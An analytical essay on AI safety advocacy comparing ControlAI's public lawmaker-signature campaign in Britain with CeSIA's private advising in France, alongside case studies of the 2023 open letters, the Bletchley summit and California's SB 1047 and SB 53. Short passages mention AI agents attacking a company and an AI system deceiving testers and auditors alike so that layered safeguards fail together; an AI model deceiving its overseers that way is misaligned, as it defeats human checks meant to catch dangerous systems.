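Few organisations publish much about their private meetings. Two that do, ControlAI in Britain and CeSIA in France, take nearly opposite approaches. ControlAI asks as many lawmakers as it can to take a public position, while CeSIA mostly advises a few officials who will never sign a public statement. Both are assessing their own work, and their readers include potential donors, so their accounts are better evidence of how advocates reason than of what they achieve.

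### Asking lawmakers to sign

ControlAI started its British campaign in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. Its policy adviser, Leticia García Martínez, wrote to lawmakers, kept writing when they didn't reply, and offered each a 45-minute briefing. She has given more than 140. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes her early briefings, which she split about evenly among MPs, members of the House of Lords, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. At least 80 percent of these lawmakers knew AI mainly from occasional use of chatbots, and few had staff with time to find out more.

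She asks each lawmaker to support a short public statement. Signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. They add that superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people, "would compromise national and global security", and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. By February 2026, more than 100 lawmakers had signed. ControlAI had earlier tested the wording on some MPs and staffers, who all predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction".

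In a private meeting, a lawmaker can ask basic questions without looking ignorant in front of reporters. But García Martínez warns that politicians are too polite to tell a visitor that an argument is stupid. A public signature is better evidence of agreement because the lawmaker risks some ridicule by giving it. ControlAI can also show it to the next lawmaker. The organisation wants to create common knowledge, meaning that lawmakers know about the risk and know that their colleagues know too. An MP who worries about extinction may keep quiet if she thinks she is the only one, and a list of 100 colleagues from several parties removes that reason for silence. In the model of one vote, each new name lowers c, the penalty that opponents can impose on the next supporter.

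Much of the material ControlAI uses in these meetings comes from public advocacy. García Martínez found that if she said on her own authority that AI could cause extinction, she would have to prove it to someone with no reason to trust her. She therefore brings the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and lets the lawmaker read the list of signatories. If the lawmaker suspects company heads of exaggerating to attract investors, she mentions Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, and employees who were willing to give up shares worth millions. She also brings recent press articles, which lawmakers may not have seen and often ask to keep, and a YouGov poll in which 87 percent of people in Britain wanted developers to prove their systems safe before releasing them.

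The statement is milder than it sounds. A cautious lawmaker can agree that scientists have warned of extinction without believing the warning, and can hardly object to the government keeping its promise. The public list of signatories shows that the staffers' prediction was wrong, but it doesn't show how many of them expect a catastrophe or would vote for a ban.

Because of this episode, García Martínez now demands much more evidence before giving up a message she cares deeply about than before changing a minor one. That served ControlAI well here, but how much an advocate cares about a phrase doesn't affect how well it works. An organisation that follows her rule should decide beforehand how many refusals would lead it to drop a message.

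### What 125 signatures show

ControlAI had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. *How Effective Is ControlAI's Parliamentary Outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, compares this with eight other British campaigns. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They disclose both facts and invite criticism.

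They report that 48.5 percent of lawmakers who hadn't already signed did so after a meeting. If each of ControlAI's roughly 160 meetings was with a different lawmaker who had not yet signed:

160 × 0.485 ≈ 78 signed after a meeting

125 − 78 = 47 signed without one

More than a third of the signatories therefore seem to have signed by email or before their meeting began. Seeing the list grow may have persuaded them, as ControlAI hoped, or they may have agreed all along. Only one in three of García Martínez's first 70 meetings succeeded, so about 60 percent of the later ones must have. Practice, the longer list or the growing news coverage of AI could explain the improvement.

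ControlAI's British subscribers also sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with five to ten signatures. That is at most one signature per 1,000 emails, compared with one for every two meetings. The emails took ControlAI's staff little time and may have made some lawmakers more willing to meet them. But the result is less encouraging than the evidence that constituents' phone calls influence legislators, perhaps because MPs know that an online tool makes emails easy to send.

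The next table compares the campaign with three of the eight others, counting only signatories at Westminster. The last column gives the number of signatories per year per staff member who worked on Parliament.

| Campaign | Signatories | Time | Parliamentary staff | Signatories per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 93 MPs and peers | 16 months | About 3 | 23 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 |
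| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 |

ControlAI did well, but not clearly better than Zero Hour or the People's Pledge. Its own accounts also give different start dates for the briefings. The comparison uses December 2024, ControlAI's page on its British work gives November, and García Martínez elsewhere gives September. A September start would reduce ControlAI's figure from 23 to 19. But the other campaigns had easier subjects. Zero Hour had more than 75,000 registered supporters and began after Parliament had passed a climate law, and most voters wanted an EU referendum before the People's Pledge existed. When ControlAI started, only one sitting legislator in the world had signed a statement on extinction from AI.

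The speed of recruitment is also a poor predictor of whether a campaign will get its law. The Big Ask comes last in the table, yet the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign started, and Parliament passed the bill in 2008. About 200,000 people had written to their MPs.

### From signatures to a bill

ControlAI (2026) says its work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. In March 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, who supports the campaign, proposed an amendment that ControlAI had helped to draft. The amendment would let the government shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. In September, Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which ControlAI had written, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

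Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister to support the bill, but that the government said it was not the right approach. An MP's own bill very rarely becomes law without the government's help. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes such bills as a way to raise awareness and pressure ministers.

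Some of this might have happened anyway. The September bill followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) connects bills in Britain and the United States with growing fear of systems escaping human control. But the March amendment came before those incidents, so they cannot explain it, and ControlAI's claim to have influenced a few MPs is therefore fairly strong. ControlAI also had a bill ready when the issue drew attention, which is sound strategy under Kingdon's theory.

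Official records show at least 530 meetings on AI between ministers and the AI industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry had 314 meetings and ControlAI had none. lgonza presents these figures as a measure of the opposition ControlAI faced, but they also show a weakness in ControlAI's method. Backbench MPs are much easier to meet than ministers, but ministers decide which bills get enough time to pass. CeSIA would have started with the executive, though ControlAI has briefed the Prime Minister's office and, according to its *Campaign Statement*, presented a draft bill there.

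### Working unseen in Paris

The co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) estimates that 70 percent of its work is invisible to outsiders because it consists of letters and memos for a single policymaker. He distinguishes three ways of behaving in a meeting, which he calls the bazooka, the useful assistant and the trusted advisor.

An advocate using the bazooka approach makes her prepared points, whatever the official wanted to discuss. This is natural if she thinks time is short and she may not get another meeting. An advocate acting as a useful assistant asks what the official is working on that month, then sends a short note about it or introduces somebody who can help, even if the subject has little to do with catastrophe. Months later, the official may call her with a question about dangerous AI. She has then become a trusted advisor and can tell an interested official what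 she really thinks.

The useful assistant closely resembles Hall and Deardorff's lobbyist, who saves an ally work, but CeSIA uses the help to earn trust from officials who may not yet be allies. For example, CeSIA helped with the questions for the G7's Hiroshima process, a voluntary reporting scheme in which AI companies publicly answer questions about how they manage risks. It proposed adding questions on whistleblower protection and on the point at which a risk becomes unacceptable. Neither idea would win many votes, but a company that answers has to put its policy in writing.

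CeSIA concentrates on the executive because the French President appoints the Prime Minister and dominates policy, and because the EU has already passed the main law on AI. The co-founder thinks that only two or three advisers have much influence on what France does next, and that persuading them takes less work than persuading a whole parliament. Annoying an official in such a small circle is riskier than annoying one of several hundred MPs, because the official can warn everyone else in the circle. With three times as many staff, the co-founder would still assign a third of them to briefing lawmakers.

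CeSIA also found that most likes on its LinkedIn posts came from people already concerned with AI safety, and that it had reached policymakers there only by direct message. Likes are an imperfect measure, since an official may read a post but not want colleagues to see that she liked it. Still, the finding is a reason not to count likes as influence. CeSIA keeps posting because a public profile gives it credibility and attracts good applicants.

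CeSIA's private work also depends on public opinion. It commissioned an OpinionWay poll in which French supporters of "red lines", or firm limits on dangerous AI, outnumbered opponents by nine to one. It uses the result to tell a political adviser that supporting the limits is politically safe. ControlAI uses its own poll in much the same way, so the two organisations differ less in how they argue in meetings than in what they ask for at the end.

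The co-founder acknowledges several limits to his approach. Each briefing takes time and cannot reach thousands of people, and an election can end his access to officials. Officials also work within the Overton window, which may not include any policy that is strong enough. Much of CeSIA's international work achieves little if the United States refuses to take part. He also accepts that public pressure may have created the opportunities that private advisers then used.

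### What critics say about unseen work

A reader who works on AI policy in France doubted that CeSIA had caused the successes for which it claimed partial credit. CeSIA's co-founder agreed that attribution is difficult and listed four results that outsiders can check now or soon: the changes to the Hiroshima questions, part of a UNESCO draft on red lines, the poll, and a video with a popular French news presenter. Two of the four are public advocacy, though most of CeSIA's work is private.

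The same reader's main objection was that nobody corrects work that others cannot see. If an organisation gives bad advice to one of the few officials who matter, the official may stop listening to everybody who works on AI safety, and the other organisations may never learn why. More private work would then make the problem worse unless its quality also improved.

The critic also thought that trusted advisers drift into flattery and may make officials more comfortable with doing little. CeSIA's co-founder had given the same warning, and said an adviser must at some point explain what he really believes. The critic wanted advisers to do so from the beginning, and to give their reasoning, so that officials would trust them for being right rather than convenient.

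CeSIA measures its success partly by how often official documents cite its recommendations. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects that officials quote language they already found acceptable, so the number of citations may show how well CeSIA has adapted to officials rather than how much it has influenced them. The objection is good, but it also applies to ControlAI. Mild statements get more signatures than demanding ones, so an organisation that counts signatures has the same incentive to ask for less. CeSIA could test its influence by recording, before it sends each memo, how likely it thinks the official is to adopt the measure without the memo.

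Behind the argument about tactics is a technical disagreement. CeSIA's co-founder thinks that people who favour private work often expect many imperfect safeguards to add up to good protection. Suppose four safeguards, such as tests, audits, incident reports and legal liability, each fail to stop one dangerous system in ten. If their failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

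or one in 10,000. But a system clever enough to deceive the testers may deceive the auditors in the same way. If every system that gets past one safeguard gets past the others, the combined chance of failure is still one in ten. Someone who expects this has little reason to spend a year adding another question to a reporting form, and good reason to campaign for a ban. The co-founder expects legal safeguards to fail for different reasons from one another, but is less sure about technical ones. He also hopes that an extra safeguard could catch a system misbehaving and so make stronger laws possible.

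If he is right, campaigners who demand only a ban may be neglecting measures that could pass, such as mandatory incident reporting. ControlAI can reply that it asks for regulation first and a ban later, and that a weak law may let politicians feel they have dealt with the problem.

### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

The Center for AI Policy privately lobbied Congress for strong laws. In two years, it had 406 meetings with congressional staff, held eight briefings, and drafted a law under which developers would need a licence and independent auditors would test their systems. In *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, a former staff member concedes that nobody really knows what impact it had. The clearest successes are three draft bills whose sponsors accepted its changes, for example to give a safety office more power. That is about one bill for every 135 meetings, though a good clause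 in a bill that passed could matter far more than a signature.

The organisation closed because it ran out of money. Its former employee admits that it hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable jobs, and lost two founding members over disagreements about direction, but also blames donors for setting too high a standard for advocacy. Donors preferred projects with quick, concrete results, and the largest donors employed about four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts. They also feared that a clumsy advocate could turn AI into a partisan issue or use up the time officials have for the subject.

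The reply to the last fear is that a good meeting makes an office more interested in AI. For instance, Senator Richard Blumenthal came to one of the organisation's events and later attended others on AI safety. However, the same account cites an estimate that the average congressional staffer has only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If that is right, one meeting can take up all of that time, and donors are right to care who gets it. The estimate and the reply can both be right only if meetings often persuade staffers to find more time.

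How badly underfunded was advocacy? The former employee's best guess is that it received 2.5 percent of about $800 million a year spent on AI safety, or $20 million. The uncertainty is enormous, because the account allows for a share of 1 to 15 percent and a total of $400 million to $2 billion:

1% × $400 million = $4 million

15% × $2 billion = $300 million

The estimate also predates the midterm campaign, for which Public First Action alone raised several times the best guess of $20 million. It is better evidence that nobody knew much about the money than that funding was short by a precise amount.

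*An Activist View of AI Governance* summarises a series of articles by the organisation's director, which includes his head count of researchers and advocates. He argues there that good policy ideas do not spread or become law unless people promote them. That is surely true, but other advocacy groups did find money, and people who knew the donors told the former employee that the organisation's own mistakes probably mattered more to its funding problems than any general dislike of advocacy.

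### The case for campaigning in public

In January 2024, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that it would put policy and communication ahead of technical research, because it no longer expected research on controlling AI to succeed in time. It wants governments to halt the most advanced AI development worldwide, and published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to make the case to general readers. No official could grant such a demand at present, so private advice alone would achieve little. Public work can still lead to official work. For example, Malo Bourgon of MIRI testified at the Canadian hearings that ControlAI says it helped to bring about.

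Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, gave a fuller defence of public campaigning in 2023. She borrowed the terms "inside game" and "outside game" from animal welfare campaigns. The inside game means working within the institutions you want to change, and the outside game means putting pressure on them from outside. Elmore thought that almost nobody in AI safety was playing the outside game. In animal welfare, by contrast, one charity can work with a meat company while another criticises the same company in public, and the pressure gives the company a reason to cooperate.

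Elmore prefers to campaign for a pause because the public can understand it and politicians cannot easily make it useless. She argues that "regulate AI" could mean almost anything, including rules that companies would welcome. A pause would also make companies prove that their systems are safe, instead of making everybody else prove that they are dangerous. Lawmakers could work out the details later, since campaigners do not write the final text of laws. Campaigning is also cheap and can use volunteers who would never have become researchers. Elmore also felt it was wrong to keep warnings from the public when the experts had not solved the problem.

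Elmore acknowledges two serious dangers. First, if a well-known politician adopted the slogan, his opponents might reject a pause simply because he supported it. She expects AI to become a party issue anyway, and recommends recruiting people of many different views. Second, a pause could make progress more abrupt. If developers kept improving their methods while their computing power was limited, they could combine those methods with much more computing power when the limit ended, causing a sudden jump in ability. Elmore suggests raising the limit gradually, though this would eventually add complicated rules to her simple demand.

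Public campaigns can also be slow. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK told Transformer that he takes hope from the British campaign against the slave trade, which combined popular support with lobbying of lawmakers. The trade was banned 20 years after the campaign's main committee was founded in 1787, which is longer than many people who fear superintelligence think they have.

### The case against a mass movement

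Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published two weeks before MIRI's book, that a mass movement would damage the cause. He begins by arguing that useful AI policies keep changing. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed amount of computing power, would already have an outdated central demand. Specialists can change their minds quickly, but supporters who have marched for a demand may regard a change as betrayal.

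He also doubts that concern about loss of control could hold a movement together. Most people who join will care more about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies, and they will see no sign that the risk of extinction has fallen. They may therefore redirect the movement to causes where they can see results. Elmore would reply that members of a broad coalition need to agree only on the pause, not on their reasons for wanting it. But that agreement would break down if a government offered to protect jobs in return for letting development continue.

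Leicht's most original objection is that paid campaigns make public support less credible. Politicians care about a few thousand callers mainly because they take the calls as evidence that many other voters feel the same. The calls are much weaker evidence if a donor paid to recruit the callers. In 2025, a proposal to stop states from regulating AI failed in the Senate partly because its opponents seemed to have genuine popular support. Leicht fears that paid campaigns would let the advocates' opponents dismiss even the support that already existed. This objection follows from Kollman's theory of outside lobbying.

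The objection is strongest against campaigns that hide who funds them. ControlAI's emails come from real constituents, although an online tool made them easy to send, and MPs can weigh them with both facts in mind. A campaign may also change what voters care about, and then their support is real even if paid advertisements won it.

Leicht also expects radical protesters to harm moderate groups (a negative radical flank effect), because the public will struggle to tell the two apart when the same donors support both. Transformer reported that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an activist purportedly made a threat, and that two campaign groups responded by condemning violence. But it also described research crediting Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads, with drawing attention to home insulation and helping more moderate groups win policy changes.

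Leicht would prefer several narrow groups, each speaking for people with a specific interest, such as young people, workers or artists. They could support particular laws without claiming to represent a general movement against AI. This would limit the damage any one group could do, but leave nobody to campaign for measures against extinction itself. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues instead that the field may get what it wants only with a broader base.

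### Which route suits which government

ControlAI and CeSIA disagree partly because they work in different political systems. In Britain, ministers come from Parliament, so an MP who attends a briefing this year may be in government next year. The French executive depends less on legislators for AI policy. At EU level, the European Parliament was decisive in extending the AI Act to general-purpose models, but officials at the European Commission now decide how strictly to enforce it. In the United States, Congress can override both companies and states and rarely repeals its laws, so a federal law is valuable but dangerous if badly written.

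These reasons are plausible, but nobody has tried the same method in all four systems and compared the results. The best test so far may come from ControlAI's expansion. One employee in Germany and one in Canada had each briefed many lawmakers by March 2026. ControlAI is also working in the United States, where Miotti called publicly for a ban in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* while the organisation was sharing a draft bill with congressional offices from both parties. If its methods succeeded in countries with strong legislatures and failed in France, CeSIA's explanation would be much more convincing.

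| Where and how | What an organisation can gain | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| UK, private | MPs who propose amendments and may later become ministers | Winning over backbenchers while ministers listen mainly to industry |
| UK, public | Pressure from constituents, as in the campaign for a climate law | Collecting signatures and emails without getting a law |
| France, private | Influence over the few advisers who shape national policy | Losing all access after an election or one bad meeting |
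| France, public | Polls that make it safe for an adviser to support a measure | Persuading voters and legislators who have little say over AI policy |
| EU, private | Better reporting rules and stricter enforcement of the AI Act | Improving details while the main danger lies outside the law |
| EU, public | Influence on the European Parliament while it is writing a law | Having little effect once officials are enforcing it |
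| US, private | Changes to the text of federal bills that could last for decades | Using up the little time staffers have for AI, against far more company lobbyists |
| US, public | Enough opposition to defeat a measure that industry wants | Dividing the parties, or losing control of what supporters demand |

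## Cases from 2023 to 2025: open letters, a summit and state laws

ControlAI and CeSIA each claim some credit for government actions that their critics say might have happened anyway. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the campaigns, but rival explanations of the same event should leave different traces they can look for, such as a date, a borrowed phrase or a record of who met whom. Political scientists call this process tracing. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group considers it well suited to advocacy and policy dialogue, which evaluators can rarely test by experiment.

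### Four tests for a claim of influence

Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sets out four tests for explanations. They differ in whether failing the test rules an explanation out, and in whether passing is enough to accept it. Suppose the charity from earlier sections claims that its article led a senator to introduce a bill on incident reporting.

| Test | Example | If the claim passes | If it fails |
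|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The senator's office subscribes to the newspaper | Slightly more plausible | Slightly less plausible |
| Hoop | The article came out before the staff began drafting | Still possible, and its rivals are somewhat weaker | Rejected |
| Smoking gun | The bill repeats an odd error from the article | Strongly supported | Not rejected |
| Doubly decisive | Complete drafting records show whether the idea came from the article | Confirmed, and its rivals are eliminated | Rejected |

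The strength of evidence depends on how much more likely it is under one explanation than under another. Suppose the charity's claim and its best rival start out equally likely. If the unusual error would appear in 30 percent of cases where the staff used the article and 1 percent where they didn't, finding it makes the odds 30 to 1 in the charity's favour. The article's publication before the drafting is weaker evidence. It must be true if the staff used the article, but if it would also be true in half the cases where they didn't, it makes the odds only 2 to 1 on its own.

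Collier adds that the same evidence can be a strong or a weak test, depending on how the researcher words the hypothesis and what she already knows. When a prime minister quotes an open letter, that is strong evidence that he has heard of it but weaker evidence that it changed his policy, because he may have chosen the policy before he read the letter and quoted it because it sounded authoritative.

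### The pause letter and the people who signed it

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity concerned with existential risks, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. If they refused, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but no major laboratory paused.

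Few of the letter's early signatories seem to have expected a pause, so the lack of one may not make the letter a plain failure. For *Why They're Worried*, an MIT student paper that was not peer reviewed, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 of them, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

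They signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Alan Winfield said a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Peter Reiner thought the letter might make it easier for companies to be cautious, since each feared losing ground if it slowed down alone. Alessandro Perilli doubted that anybody close to building human-level AI would let researchers get in the way, and hoped governments would apply pressure instead.

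If attention was the aim, the letter succeeded. I discount the signatories' accounts of their aims somewhat, because Struckman and Kupiec questioned them after the letter had become famous and the laboratories had continued their work. By May, a signatory who had hoped for a pause in March had good reason to remember hoping for less. Only about a quarter of the people Struckman and Kupiec contacted replied, and they contacted no one who had refused to sign.

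### The road to Bletchley

The Center for AI Safety published the second letter on 30 May 2023, a single sentence calling for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, counted more than 350 signatories and reported that the British government still favoured light regulation. The government held the first AI safety summit five months after the letter.

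| Date in 2023 | In public | In private |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March | FLI publishes the pause letter | |
| April | Britain sets up an AI taskforce with £100 million | |
| 24 May | The government says it discussed "existential threats" with company heads | Rishi Sunak, the Prime Minister, asks them for early access to their models |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement | |
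| 12 June | Sunak announces the access deal | Officials still have to work out what it means |
| From September | | Sunak's representatives hold talks with governments and AI companies |
| 26 October | Sunak quotes the extinction statement and announces an AI Safety Institute | |
| 1–2 November | The summit meets at Bletchley Park | |

The October speech contains the clearest sign of public advocacy in this case. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) read out the whole extinction statement and argued that leaders have a responsibility to act when so many of a technology's biggest developers warn about it. The speech clearly shows that the statement reached him and that he found it useful, but it is harder to establish whether it changed what he did.

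The taskforce and its £100 million came before the statement, and the new institute grew out of the taskforce. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) shows that existential threats were already on Sunak's agenda six days before the Center for AI Safety published the statement. The statement therefore cannot have been the original cause of his interest. The pause letter could have been, but so could the release of GPT-4 earlier in March.

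TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) seems to give the statement a larger role. Two people with knowledge of the 24 May meeting told TIME that Sunak asked the company heads why they had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. This would be excellent evidence, but the statement was not yet public. The sources may have merged two conversations, or Sunak may have seen the text early. He probably did not mean the pause letter, since none of the three had signed it. TIME also reports that he invited them to the summit at this meeting, which would mean that the plan for a summit predated the statement too. I would not rely heavily on that date, since it comes from the same account.

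The statement may have made it easier for Sunak to talk about extinction. In the week it came out, he told broadcasters he wanted people to be reassured that the government was "looking very carefully at this" (STV News, *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*). Asked about existential risk at London Tech Week in June, he first mentioned jobs and misuse, then attributed the larger fear to other people (The Independent, *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*). By October, he was raising loss of control himself, and the experts' statement made him less likely to look foolish for doing so. In the model of one vote, this would be a fall in c.

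A newspaper article may have had a more direct effect than either letter. In April 2023, the investor Ian Hogarth warned in the Financial Times about a race to build "God-like AI", and in June the government made him chair of the taskforce. The timing is consistent with the article having influenced his appointment, but Hogarth had also invested in AI companies for years and co-written a well-known annual report on the field, so ministers had other reasons to choose him.

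Sunak also had his own reasons for holding the summit. He told his audience that leadership in safe AI would bring jobs and investment to Britain, and the Institute for Government thought a post-Brexit government would want to show it could offer a flexible alternative to the EU's rules. National ambition explains why Britain hosted a summit on AI, but it explains less well why the summit concentrated on catastrophic risks, since a government that only wanted investment could have held an event to promote the industry.

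The private meeting in May produced a promise from the companies to give access to unreleased models, which the extinction statement had not asked for. According to TIME, British officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, but the companies refused to hand over their most valuable property. The officials dropped the request when it became clear that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface. The two sides agreed that the tests would run on the companies' own servers and that the companies would not keep logs of them. By January 2025, the institute had tested 16 models, but the government could not easily make public use of what it learned, and the institute often disclosed neither its results nor whether the companies had acted on them.

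Companies also had more access to the summit preparations than most campaigners did. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes talks with countries and leading AI developers, and a roundtable for civil society groups. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) reports that more than 100 signatories responded with an open letter asking for workers and communities to have a voice. Schattschneider would have called this public appeal socialising the conflict.

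At Bletchley, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of AI. Several governments and companies also agreed to state-led testing of AI models before release, according to the UK government. In *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, Perrigo (2023) summed up the summit as "limited, but meaningful, progress". Sunak had already said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", so officials accepted much of the advocates' account of the problem without adopting a binding remedy.

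Transformer credits the British institute, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI and some of the safety requirements in the EU's AI Act to people working inside government. It also points out that these gains were fragile. Donald Trump rescinded the order, and the EU moved to dilute and delay parts of its law.

### What critics said about the 2023 letters

Critics accused prominent signatories of trying to shut out competitors, as *Measuring the Machine* (2026) recounts. Joanna Bryson called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference". Meredith Whittaker objected that some of the people asking for restraint ran the companies and could have restrained themselves. Others complained that the signatories ignored existing harm to people and the environment.

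The usual reply to Whittaker is that a company which stops alone falls behind. Benjamin Kuipers, one of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, thought the companies did not want to destroy the world but did not trust one another to stop. This is a fair defence of the pause letter, which asked everybody to stop together. It is a weaker defence of company heads who signed only the extinction statement, because that statement committed them to nothing and they could have promised to pause if their rivals did.

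The complaint about present harms applies more to the wording of the extinction statement than to the people who signed the earlier letter. Struckman and Kupiec's interviewees worried about misinformation, lost jobs, the environment and the concentration of power, and often signed for those reasons, but the public would not have learned this from the headlines.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, raise a more serious problem, which is how officials interpreted the extinction statement. Less than two weeks after it appeared, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war, as if all experts agreed. Experts disagree about whether AI will surpass people at all, and about what would happen if it did. Fisher and Severini think these disagreements depend largely on beliefs about history and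 technological change, on which computer scientists have no special authority. Hinton himself attributed some of the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and said he was mildly depressed.

Guterres left out the disagreement among experts, but Sunak quoted the same sentence and told his audience that some experts think the danger will never arise. An official can therefore use an open letter honestly. The format still makes it easy to overstate agreement, because a list of signatures leaves out everyone who declined to sign and doesn't show how little the signatories may agree on. An advocate who takes such a letter into a meeting could also bring a survey of the whole field.

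### California's two bills

Open letters like these can succeed without leading to a law. In February 2024, the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The Center for AI Safety's Action Fund co-sponsored the bill. Hinton and Bengio supported it publicly, as did more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi.

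Some of the bargaining also took place in public letters. Anthropic asked for changes in July, and Wiener accepted several of them, dropping a proposed new regulator and limiting the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. Dario Amodei then wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. The legislature passed the bill by a wide margin, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

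In his veto message, Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also announced that Li and other experts would advise him on what to do instead. Their final report, published in June 2025, recommended transparency, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. In July, Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, along these lines. Anthropic endorsed it in September, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

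| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down | No such duty |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
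| Heaviest duties fall on | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |

Hinton and Bengio supported SB 1047 and it still didn't become law, so the backing of famous scientists isn't always enough to get a bill enacted. Their support may have helped it through the legislature, where many members had to take a public position. The final decision was the governor's, and he heard from opponents in his own party and in the state's most valuable industry. Nobody outside those conversations knows which of them, if any, influenced him.

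The evidence of influence is clearer for the experts' report. Newsom commissioned it, its main recommendations reappear in SB 53, and Wiener rewrote the bill within weeks of the report's publication. But SB 53 differs from the vetoed bill in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the report's effect. SB 53 was much less demanding for companies. Several had already published their own safety frameworks, and the EU had just issued a code of practice that called for similar documents, so complying with the law would require little more of them. Newsom might also have found it embarrassing to veto a second AI safety bill.

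SB 1047 contributed to later legislation despite being vetoed, since Newsom announced the expert group in response to it. Without that fight, Wiener would probably have had no report to draw on. The first bill also made the second look moderate, which is consistent with a positive radical flank effect. However, the law came a year later and without the audits. It gave charities that wanted incident reporting roughly what they had asked for, but did not provide the independent checks of developers' claims that others wanted.

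### The federal ban on state AI laws

Four months before Newsom signed SB 53, the House of Representatives passed a version of President Trump's tax and spending bill that would have barred states from enforcing most regulation of AI for ten years. Supporters of the ban argued that companies could not work under 50 different sets of rules. On 5 June 2025, Amodei replied in the New York Times that a ten-year ban was "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology changing so quickly. He proposed a federal standard that would make leading developers disclose how they test their models. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

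An AI company publicly opposed a measure that much of its industry wanted, and the measure failed less than four weeks later. Other events in that period make his article look less important.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 May | Forty attorneys general from both parties urge Congress to reject the ban |
| 22 May | The House passes the bill by one vote |
| 3 June | About 260 state legislators object, and the Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene says she had not known the ban was in the bill |
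| 5 June | Amodei's article appears |
| 27 June | Seventeen Republican governors ask the Senate to remove the ban |
| 29 June | Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz agree on a five-year version with exceptions |
| 30 June | Blackburn abandons the agreement |
| 1 July | The Senate votes 99 to 1 |

The margin is also misleading. Once the compromise had collapsed, senators had no reason to defend a ban that was going to fail, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. Democrats held 47 seats and opposed the ban, so its opponents needed only four Republicans. An account of the ban's defeat therefore has to explain why those few Republicans opposed it, especially Blackburn, whose withdrawal ended the compromise.

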